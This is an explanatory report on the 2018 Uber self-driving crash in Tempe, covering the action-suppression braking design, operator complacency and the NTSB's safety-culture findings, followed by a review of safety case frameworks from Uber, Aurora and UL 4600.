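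Uber's ADS resolved most conflicts with gentle changes of speed or course. According to the NTSB, Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is smooth for passengers but slow in an emergency.

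When the ADS detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It held back the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the hazard remained afterwards, the response depended on whether braking could prevent the collision.

- If braking within the two limits would prevent it, the ADS braked as hard as the limits allowed.
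- If not, the ADS sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually. It did not use the maximum permitted braking merely to make the impact less severe.

After the delay, the ADS would probably have braked hard for a real obstacle only rarely, mostly when the obstacle had moved or the software had misjudged it. At 43.2 mph, the Volvo's speed when suppression began, a vehicle needs about 40 metres to stop within both limits. On a simple reading of the rule, any stationary obstacle in the lane that the software first recognised closer than that was an emergency. The vehicle would travel another 19 metres during the delay, so even an obstacle that had been 40 metres away would then be too close for the permitted braking, and roughly at the limit of what the Volvo's brakes could do at full force.

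When suppression began in Tempe, the car would have had to brake at about 8.5 m/s² to stop short of Herzberg. This was more than Uber permitted but slightly less than the 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) that the police thought the Volvo could manage. One second later she was less than 4 metres ahead, and no car could have stopped in time. The ADS sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the NTSB could not establish whether the slowdown started before the operator took the wheel.

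### The Volvo systems that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver does not respond. Both could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. They worked whenever a person was driving, but Uber, with Volvo's help, had set them to switch off when its own ADS took control.

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize one system if both commanded braking at once.

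These were real engineering conflicts, but Uber did not replace everything it had removed. The NTSB found that the ADS was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's production system. Volvo's system, for example, would brake to soften an impact it could not prevent.

In Volvo's simulations, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. The car did not have to stop completely in those 17 cases, because slowing down gave the pedestrian time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

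These results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB reports that the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, or 30 mph for a cyclist, and that this function worked only up to 43 mph. The Volvo was travelling at about 43 or 44 mph, so an impact below 10 mph would require a larger reduction than either figure.

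Physical tests give some independent support to the NTSB's view that the production system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, drove the same model at the Tempe speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, found that a related Volvo with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph.

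The warning might have helped even without automatic braking. Herzberg was about 48 metres ahead 2.5 seconds before impact. The operator later took about a second from looking up to turning the wheel. If the warning had made the operator look up and she had braked fully about a second later, the Volvo would have had about 28 metres left and needed about 21 to stop. But she might not have braked, since in the actual crash she steered first and did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

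### What earlier braking could have achieved

The illustration below compares the braking limits from the moment suppression began. It assumes the Volvo was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second), Herzberg was 22 metres ahead, and braking started immediately. It ignores steering and any delay in the brakes.

| Braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.92 g immediately | None; the car stops after about 20.7 metres |
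| 7 m/s² immediately | 18 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | 24 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |

For constant braking, the square of the impact speed equals the square of the starting speed minus twice the deceleration times the distance. At 7 m/s², the square of the impact speed is 373 − 308 = 65, so the impact speed is 8.1 m/s, or 18 mph.

With a jerk limit, deceleration builds from zero. At 5 m/s³, the car covers the 22 metres in 1.22 seconds and hits her at 15.6 m/s, before its deceleration reaches the 7 m/s² cap. At 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, deceleration reaches the cap in 0.35 seconds, when the car has travelled 6.6 metres and slowed to 18.1 m/s. It then brakes at the cap for the remaining 15.4 metres and hits her at 10.6 m/s.

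The Volvo hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. Removing only the one-second delay, the most striking part of Uber's design, would have reduced that modestly, to a calculated 35 mph, because the jerk limit would still have kept the brakes from building up in time. That estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since the Volvo was already slowing at about 1.2 m/s² for its planned turn. Starting from that deceleration gives about 31 mph. Uber would have had to change the jerk limit as well to bring the impact speed below 25 mph.

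In the first row, the car stops completely with just over a metre to spare, but the distance of 22 metres is an estimate. If the brakes took a fifth of a second to respond, the car would still hit her at about 15 mph.

Even so, braking that fails to prevent a crash can make it much less severe, because impact energy depends on the square of the speed. An impact at 24 mph has less than 40% of the energy of one at 39 mph. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) relays the company's account that the taxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Under Uber's 2018 rule, an ADS facing an unavoidable collision would not have braked hard.

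### Why a developer might hold back the brakes

Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms could make the vehicle "engage in unnecessary extreme maneuvers". Its crash record gave it some reason to worry about being hit from behind. According to the NTSB, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended Uber's. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed hard braking, and drivers also run into cars that have stopped normally.

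False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a detector is good, because real emergencies are rare. In a hypothetical example, a test fleet meets 10 emergencies in a million miles. Its software detects all of them but also raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles. Over the million miles, it raises 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

Suppose a fleet's vehicles detect 10 real emergencies and 1,000 false ones. If they brake hard every time, and one false stop in 500 causes a rear-end collision, the fleet has two such collisions. If they wait for the operator instead, and waiting eliminates all the false stops, the fleet has no rear-end collisions from false stops, but it crashes in every real emergency the operator misses. Waiting produces fewer crashes if the operator misses fewer than two of the 10 real emergencies.

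Counting crashes equally makes the delay look better than it is, because hitting a pedestrian is usually much worse than a rear-end collision between cars. If it is ten times as bad, waiting does more harm than braking once the operator misses more than one real emergency in 50. With ten times as many false alarms, that threshold rises to one in five. A delay may therefore make sense when the software is very unreliable and the operators are very reliable, but becomes harder to justify as the software improves.

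Uber also had options between full braking and no braking. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s² during the one-second suppression period would have slowed the Volvo by nearly 7 mph, with less risk of a rear-end collision than a hard stop. An immediate chime to alert the operator would have carried even less risk, although people who hear a hundred false chimes for every real one may start to ignore them.

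The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system still in development. It objected more strongly to combining that delay with a design that would not brake just to reduce an impact, which removed protection when the operator also failed to act.

### Whether the operator covered the gap

Uber had some reason to rely on the operator, who could see the road for herself and did not need the ADS to recognise a hazard before she could react. Uber instructed operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact.

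The delay applied whether or not the operator was paying attention. An operator watching the road might have braked before suppression began, but one looking elsewhere received no warning until the one-second delay ended, which in Tempe was 0.2 seconds before impact. People tend to pay less attention to automation that usually works, so the operator was likely to lapse much more often than Uber's design could tolerate.

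More recent crashes also give reason for doubt. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) covers a federal inquiry into Avride, a robotaxi developer that works with Uber. Its vehicles crashed 16 times in Austin and Dallas under human supervision, and the reports note only one attempt by a safety monitor to intervene. Some hit stationary objects, including a dumpster.

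Crash reports cannot show how often monitors succeed, because a successful intervention usually leaves no crash to report. In some of the Avride cases, another driver turned into the taxi, so the monitor may have had little chance to prevent the crash. The crashes are still evidence against any argument that a person behind the wheel is sufficient protection.

Operators are even less able to correct false braking than missed braking. They can brake when the software fails to, but they can hardly undo a hard stop before the car behind reaches them. This supports Uber's decision to leave emergency braking to the operator, provided she was watching.

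### Removing the delay

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's warning and braking systems on alongside its own ADS. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority. Uber therefore needed at most nine months to resolve the conflicts that had led it to disable Volvo's systems.

Uber also removed action suppression after shortening the delay and testing the effect. It raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed the ADS to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.

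The low speed of Uber's Pittsburgh loop made needless hard braking less likely and less dangerous than it would have been in Tempe. At 25 mph, a vehicle with the new limits needs about 11 metres to stop, compared with about 30 metres at 43.2 mph. The software therefore does not have to look as far ahead, and fewer situations call for emergency braking. Rear-end collisions are also likely to be less severe at the lower speed.

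### Hard braking at Cruise and Zoox

Hard braking also carries a crash risk. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry after three crashes in which a Cruise vehicle braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind and hit it. All three Cruise vehicles had a safety driver on board.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the agency's closing summary of the inquiry, reports 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes to which Cruise's vehicles contributed. Four of the crashes injured vulnerable road users (people outside cars, such as cyclists). False braking can therefore also hurt people without a car's protection, which weakens the assumption that rear-end collisions do little harm.

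Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760, close to the one in 500 in the invented example. But NHTSA counted every event above certain thresholds, whether or not the braking was appropriate. If much of the braking was justified, the crash risk from unjustified braking could be higher than one in 760.

At NHTSA's request, Cruise filed a recall of the software in all 1,194 of its vehicles in August 2024. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) says the company disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. Cruise had told the agency that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers did. That comparison does not show whether the braking was justified, since a driver who brakes hard ten times for real hazards may be safer than an ADS that brakes hard five times without reason.

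Cruise said the ADS could brake unexpectedly because it wrongly predicted the path of someone following closely, lost sensor precision at such close range, or reacted mistakenly to something ahead. The recall formally recorded a software fix that Cruise had already made.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar dispute with NHTSA. In April 2024, motorcycles hit two of its test vehicles from behind within four days, both with a safety driver on board. According to Zoox, one vehicle in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a bicyclist beside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating to overtake, and the other, in San Francisco, wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcyclist passing between lanes. Reuters' *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles* reports that both motorcyclists were injured.

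Zoox argued that neither fault was a safety defect, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was low. It nevertheless filed a recall in March 2025, covering 258 units (NHTSA, 2025). Zoox had updated the software the previous year and said the faults had not recurred since April 2024.

Developers can reduce false braking by making the software less ready to brake, but it may then brake too late for someone like Herzberg. Better prediction can reduce both errors. Cruise said that its updates improved perception, prediction and planning, and the data it gave NHTSA showed fewer hard-braking incidents. Neither Cruise's filing nor NHTSA's closing summary gives a figure for how often the updated software failed to brake when it should have. In a safety case, a developer would need to report both error rates for the same version of the software, because a change that lowers one can raise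 the other.

### False braking in ordinary cars and trucks

Production vehicles have the same problem, although a human driver remains responsible for them. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled up to 421,078 vehicles because their automatic braking could activate too early. TFLcar's *Hyundai Recalls More than 421,000 Tuscon, Santa Cruz Vehicles* (2026) reports 376 complaints, including four rear-end crashes with four injuries. Hyundai's remedy was to recalibrate the software to brake closer to when drivers would expect.

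Hyundai described the original software as "conservatively tuned", according to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026). Here "conservatively" meant braking readily, whereas Uber had thought it safer to wait.

NHTSA also closed a four-year inquiry into Teslas that slowed suddenly on highways with nothing ahead. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in early 2026, after software updates. The fall is encouraging, but complaints are an imperfect measure because owners may stop reporting a fault they have become used to.

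Some false braking has a simpler cause. In late 2026 the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks because a software error made the braking system misjudge where its radar was mounted, so it could brake for objects in the next lane. *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, an article in the trucking publication Land Line, also reports that Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, found that driverless cars were stopping abruptly for no reason.

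Soon after the Paccar recall, NHTSA postponed its 2029 requirement for automatic emergency braking in new passenger vehicles by two years. According to Land Line, the agency said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

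## Uber's test operators and the finding of inadequate safety culture

Uber relied on its operators to catch what the software missed, so its case for testing on public roads depended on their paying attention. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it gathered very little evidence that the remaining operator was watching the road.

### From two operators to one

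Until September 2017, a second operator, called an event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the vehicle's path and noted anything unusual for the engineers. In September and October, Uber added this job to the duties of the operator behind the wheel.

Uber told NTSB investigators that it used one person per car because this allowed it to run more cars and because a new dashboard tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do with one or two touches.

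The NTSB agreed that the tablet made tagging easier but concluded that the remaining operator had more to do than before and had to look away from the road to do it. Uber had also removed someone who might spot a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver to do the job. The laptop took up part of the tagger's attention, so that person was only a partial lookout, but few operators would stream a television programme for 40 minutes beside a colleague. Uber also encouraged operators to report each other's infractions, which became much harder once they worked alone.

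Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn't Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018) quotes press reports of pressure inside Uber to give the chief executive a faultless ride in April 2018 and to launch a driverless service by the end of that year. This pressure is consistent with Uber's stated wish to run more cars, but it does not establish why the company dropped the second operator.

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, joined Uber in June 2017 and began training as a tagger. Uber switched her to the single-operator role on 25 October. By the night of the crash she had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her an award for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

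### What Uber knew about its operators

Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel and classed it as a critical infraction, punishable by dismissal. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers reviewing driver-facing video identified 18 operators who had broken the rule. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine, so it did not apply the penalty consistently.

Those 18 cases can't be turned into a rate, because Uber kept a record of a spot-check only when managers found something. Uber said the checks were random, but also said they were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction. The 18 could therefore be nearly all the offenders or a small fraction of them.

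Uber would have learned much more from a modest random sample. If managers had reviewed 300 randomly chosen trips and found no phone use, they could have been about 95% confident that it happened on fewer than 1% of trips. If they had found phone use on 30, they would have known that the main protection in their test programme was unreliable.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. The recording of the crash trip suggests that a few minutes of viewing could have been enough:

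- She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.
- Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, during her first lap of the route. At 45 mph a car covers more than 500 metres in that time.
- In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times.

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash, and her account with a video service streamed a programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., covering the whole trip. The video from that one night does not show how she behaved on the other 73 runs.

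### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. An operator who checks the road a thousand times and never needs to act gets the same result whether or not they check. The habit of checking therefore weakens, even though the operator can't predict when they will need to act.

The NTSB drew its evidence mainly from other fields. It cited a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people monitored several simulated industrial systems, and 2001 research by Metzger and Parasuraman on air traffic control. It also cited studies of aviation crashes and its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground. According to the NTSB, this research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and detect fewer failures when they are rare.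 Complacency is milder when the task is simple.

None of that work tested people supervising a car still in development on public roads. But the NTSB had named driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes involving partly automated production cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. The recent Avride crashes, in which monitors seldom intervened, are consistent with the same problem.

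Uber's software was not especially reliable, which complicates the explanation. Mother Jones quotes reports that Uber's target in Arizona was 13 miles per intervention and that the company was struggling to meet it. On an 11.2-mile loop, an operator would therefore have had to intervene roughly once a lap. About 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez took over within three seconds when the system alerted her that it was disengaging.

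Operators may have become complacent even though they took over often. An operator who mostly handles announced disengagements and awkward but harmless manoeuvres may come to expect a warning, or at least time to react. Deadly failures without warning were extremely rare, and none of the fleet's earlier trips on this route had killed anyone.

*Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, a post on Templeton's website 4brad, shows how much the safety of testing depends on the operator. If a car misses something every 100 miles and the operator catches 999 of every 1,000 misses, a problem gets past both of them once in 100,000 miles. If engineers then improve the software so that it misses something only every 1,000 miles, but operators relax and catch only 99 of every 100 misses, a problem still gets through once in 100,000 miles, so the tests are no safer.

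If an operator looked away 34% of the time, and caught every problem while looking up and none while looking down, a problem in Templeton's first car would go uncaught about every 300 miles. This estimate is too pessimistic for hazards that last longer than a glance. In Tempe, though, the operator's downward glance lasted five of the six seconds before impact.

### The probable cause and the culture findings

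In November 2019 the NTSB's three members voted unanimously on the probable cause of the crash (Insurance Journal, 2019). They attributed it to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". They also named five contributing factors.

| Who | Contributing factor |
|---|---|
| Uber ATG | Inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk |
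| Uber ATG | Ineffective oversight of vehicle operators |
| Uber ATG | No adequate mechanisms for dealing with operators' automation complacency |
| The pedestrian | Crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired |
| Arizona Department of Transportation | Insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing |

The NTSB called the three factors at Uber "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It used "safety culture" to mean the values, attitudes and competencies that shape how an organisation manages safety.

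The report ties the finding of inadequate safety culture to specific gaps. Uber ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no dedicated safety manager to assess the risk of road tests. The head of operations, who was in charge of running the tests, also had to judge whether they were too dangerous, and he lacked experience in safety management.

Regular video checks could have caught or deterred Vasquez's phone use, so the lack of them has a clearer connection to the crash than Uber's neglect of its drug-testing policy. Uber never tested Vasquez, even after the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found no sign that she was impaired, so this lapse did not contribute to the crash, but it shows that Uber also failed to enforce rules unrelated to phones.

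When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash and following a wider reorganisation, it put a second operator back in each car. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Before introducing this direct check, Uber had largely trusted its operators to watch the road.

### The email of 13 March 2018

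Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the automated vehicle unit, its vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. According to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), the outlet had verified the claims with current and former employees.

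Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. He also claimed that operators often did not pay attention, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Smart Cities Dive reports that he complained Uber had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove onto a sidewalk. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) notes that he proposed putting a second person back in every vehicle.

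Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with the NTSB's. Damage nearly every other day would mean up to 14 cases in February, but Uber recorded 37 in autonomous mode over about 18 months. Miller may have included damage during manual driving, or scrapes too minor for Uber's list. He also wrote that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal, but Uber dismissed half the operators it caught using phones.

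The email is stronger evidence of what Uber's executives had been told than of how often its cars hit things. They had received a written warning about inattentive operators and a description of the remedy that Uber later adopted. Uber said its internal safety review after the crash had covered the points in the email. The five days between the email and the crash gave Uber little time to recruit and train more staff, but enough to suspend testing or start checking the videos.

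### The criminal case

The Maricopa County Attorney's office would normally have handled the case, but the county attorney had worked with Uber on what the law firm Jones Day (2019) describes as a public safety campaign, so the office passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation".

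Polk gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether she found the evidence weak or thought that Arizona law did not cover this kind of corporate failing. She returned the case to Maricopa because the conflict of interest ended once Uber no longer faced possible charges. She also warned that the video of the collision probably did not accurately show what happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

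In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to KTNV. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The plea agreement allowed the offence to become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided how far the research on complacency, or Uber's lack of supervision, reduced her responsibility.

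### Whether the operator should come first

The case for naming the operator first is that her attention alone would probably have prevented the death. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian already in the next lane. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. Vasquez also knew that drivers were not supposed to look at their phones. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a magazine feature about her, describes a poster in Uber's garage that warned them against it. Her programme began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her distraction was not simply a lapse of attention late in a dull shift.

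Visual Expert, a site on human factors, praises the NTSB report's account of how badly people supervise automation, but says the report contradicts that account by concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. If people reliably fail at a task, a company that gives them the task without support should expect them to fail. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. This objection is weaker because Uber had told operators to watch the road throughout, and an operator who did so would have had seconds to respond.

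When prosecutors charged the operator, Streetsblog California's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported fears among safety advocates that the case would leave her employer, the carmaker and the road's designers unaccountable. Polk's decision not to prosecute Uber came eight months before the NTSB's ranking, so the ranking cannot explain it. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

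Complacency is a better explanation for an operator's eyes wandering from the road than for a decision to stream television, although 73 uneventful runs may have made streaming feel safe. The order in which the NTSB listed the causes is therefore defensible as an account of that night, but it is a poor guide to preventing another crash. If Uber had replaced Vasquez, another operator would have been alone in the car with the same task, and anyone checking the video would have been just as unlikely. Better supervision would have applied to every operator in the fleet, including Vasquez.

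By February 2018, Uber had 18 documented cases that cast doubt on any argument that its operators would intervene in time. To resolve that doubt, the company would have had to measure how often operators looked away from the road, and it already had the cameras to do so.

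## Public safety case frameworks from Uber ATG, Aurora and Waymo, 2018 to 2026

In July 2019, 16 months after the Tempe crash, Uber published the outline of a safety argument for its vehicles. Aurora, a rival developer, bought Uber ATG in January 2021 and published a very similar outline that August. In 2025 Aurora started running trucks without drivers, using a safety case built on that outline.

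### From Uber's report to a framework

Uber's VSSA of November 2018 mainly described the company's plans. It came out alongside an independent review of Uber's safety culture. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* summarises the review's recommendations, which included a safety management system and better safety training.

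Koopman (2018), in *Uber ATG Safety Report*, called Uber's material perhaps the most thorough that any developer had published. But he found its section on system safety mostly aspirational and saw nothing that looked like a formal safety case. Uber's diagram of its software process emphasised fixing bugs found in testing and had no boxes for requirements, architecture or design. Koopman accepted that this mattered less while operators were on board, so he also asked for data on how often they became distracted.

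In June 2019, an Uber safety director told a workshop that the company was "developing a safety case" around five principles, according to his slides on NIST's website. Uber published its framework three weeks later. Its top claim was that Uber's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads", Quartz reported. Uber wanted other companies to adopt the framework. Quartz wrote that regulators could then, in theory, set benchmarks for companies to meet, such as an acceptable failure rate. An Uber manager called the first version "imperfect" and said it would take time to finalise.

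In a mailing list discussion among safety engineers, Martyn Thomas wrote that the framework did not come close to addressing hard questions such as "how safe is safe enough?" and what evidence would show that a vehicle had reached that level. Hunter (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, replied that Uber had meant to publish only the first layers, though he too wanted to see the strategy and context behind the goals. Uber had stated a specific goal for over-the-air updates, to shorten the time a vehicle stayed vulnerable to hackers, which allowed Hunter to object that an update can itself make a vehicle unsafe.

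### Aurora's claims and how it draws them

Aurora (2021) described itself as the only company "currently operating in our industry" to have shared a safety case framework. The wording was careful, since Uber ATG had done so two years earlier but had since become part of Aurora. Nat Beuse, Uber's head of safety in 2019, now held a similar post at Aurora. The top claim was the same apart from the company's name, and so were the five principles beneath it. Aurora gives each principle a numbered claim:

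| Claim | Principle | What Aurora claims |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Proficient | The vehicle is "acceptably safe during nominal operation" |
| G2 | Fail-Safe | The vehicle is "acceptably safe in presence of faults and failures" |
| G3 | Continuously Improving | Aurora evaluates identified issues that pose an unreasonable risk and resolves them "with appropriate corrective and preventative actions" |
| G4 | Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in case of "reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events" |
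| G5 | Trustworthy | "The self-driving enterprise is trustworthy" |

Three of the five claims repeat the words "acceptably safe", so dividing up the top claim does not establish how much risk is acceptable. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) explains the phrase by comparison with showers and seat belts but gives no number. In its explanation, precautions reduce the risk of an everyday activity until people can do it without significant danger to themselves or others.

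Researchers at the University of York developed goal-structuring notation (GSN), a way of drawing safety arguments, in the 1990s. The letter G stands for "goal", which is a claim and appears in a rectangle. Arrows lead down from each goal to the narrower goals that support it, often through a parallelogram containing the strategy, or the reason for dividing the claim that way. Circles at the bottom, called solutions, refer to evidence. Other symbols record assumptions and context, such as the ODD. A small diamond under a goal means its support is not yet developed.

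In GSN, the earlier claim that "the vehicle yields to pedestrians" would be a goal, with two goals beneath it: recognising pedestrians in time and giving way to them. The strategy would be to argue for each step separately, and circles would contain the test results. The diagram makes a missing branch easier to spot, but it does not show whether the evidence is good, because a circle marked "track test results" looks the same whether the tests were thorough or trivial. Aurora's *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021) says the company combines GSN with ordinary prose.

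### One claim and its evidence

Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, trace one of Aurora's claims to the evidence it might need. The claim, G5.1.1.1.3 under Trustworthy, is that continually "prevailing industry best practices and standards are reviewed and adherence documented". Aurora has published only the top four levels of its framework, and the claim's number suggests it lies below them.

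The evidence might include a procedure for finding new standards, a library of the standards found, and records of how Aurora conforms to each. Beuse and Lieu would also expect evidence under G1 that links the standards to engineering requirements. A reviewer could pick one standard from the library, such as ISO 21448, find the requirements that Aurora derived from it, and look for the tests of those requirements. If the reviewer couldn't trace the standard beyond the library, the paperwork for G5.1.1.1.3 might still be complete, but the reviewer would learn little about the truck from it.

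Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) distinguishes product evidence, such as specifications and test results, from process evidence, which shows that people produced those results systematically. The claim about standards rests mostly on process evidence. It does not specify which standards count or how closely Aurora must follow them. Beuse and Lieu say this is deliberate, so that Aurora can drop an outdated standard without rewriting its argument.

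### Framework and completed case

A framework contains the claims a company thinks it needs to support. A safety case contains the claims relevant to one use, along with the evidence for them. Aurora calls selecting the relevant claims "tailoring". Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving on public roads with an operator, almost 500 without one, and about 550 for driverless vehicles that customers own and operate.

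For vehicles without an operator, Aurora drops claims about hiring and training operators and about who may have the keys. It adds others, such as the claim that the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop when it detects a fault.

Aurora assigns each claim to a team, which gathers evidence, and the company then assesses whether that evidence is sufficient. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives can approve, restrict or postpone the planned operation. Aurora calls the case closed when it has dealt with all the claims.

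According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), Aurora can close a case even if the system fails to meet a requirement, as long as it resolves or mitigates the risk or the board accepts it. Some such procedure is unavoidable, because any complex vehicle goes into service with known weaknesses. But the public account of the release process does not list any risks the board has accepted, and outsiders would learn a lot from such a list.

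### What the public versions leave out

Aurora says it will set "an acceptable level of performance" before any driverless launch and will measure the system against it, but does not say what that level is. It gives hard braking as an example of a measure it watches. A rising rate would prompt an investigation, according to Aurora, but it does not state the usual rate or how large an increase would trigger one.

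The report includes Aurora's simulations of fatal collisions involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the collision, and Aurora says the system would have prevented all 29. This evidence is relevant because the crashes were real. However, it covers mistakes that human drivers made, and an ADS may crash for other reasons, as Uber's did in Tempe. The results also depend on assumptions about what the sensors would have detected.

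Counter-evidence is the largest gap in Aurora's public framework. Readers can see what Aurora wants to show, but not which tests went badly, which objections its engineers raised or how the company answered them. GSN can represent this material, since a 2021 revision of its community standard added symbols for challenges to a claim.

Developers give two main reasons for publishing so little detail. Beuse and Lieu say that general wording gives engineering teams flexibility and keeps the framework valid for longer. They also say that a case may contain thousands of pieces of evidence, which few readers could follow without explanation, so they would prefer a report that summarises it. Both reasons have some merit, but neither justifies leaving the performance level or the main accepted risks out of a summary. Developers may also want to protect commercial secrets and avoid lawsuits, though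 Beuse and Lieu do not give these reasons.

They also argue against making safety cases compulsory, because a company might then treat the work as a box-ticking exercise. Yet they want every developer to "openly share their safety case". Their definition of a safety case includes the evidence, so Aurora's own publications fall well short of openly sharing one.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety of autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the standards organisation UL. It specifies what a safety case should cover but sets no maximum crash rate. Much of it lists topics and known pitfalls that the developer must address or justify leaving out. Because people outside the developer's company compiled the list, it may include defeaters that the company would have missed.

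The standard also requires an independent assessment, in which someone who did not build the safety case checks how thorough it is. Beuse and Lieu note the emphasis on making this assessment repeatable. The assessor does not decide how much risk society should accept.

After launch, the developer has to keep checking the case with safety performance indicators. In UL 4600 these are measurements with limits, tied to particular claims. For the earlier claim that the ADS recognises pedestrians at least 39 metres away at 45 mph, the developer could record the recognition distance for every pedestrian its fleet meets and set a limit of one late recognition in 10,000. If the fleet exceeded the limit, the claim would be in doubt even if nobody had been hurt. Aurora uses the term more loosely, for metrics that "signal potentially elevated risk", although it says they also support many claims in its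 case.

UL 4600 does not cover road tests of prototypes supervised by human operators, the kind of test involved in the Tempe crash. Beuse and Lieu explain that the exclusion was deliberate. Aurora was running such tests, so it had to write its own claims for them.

### Waymo's absence of unreasonable risk

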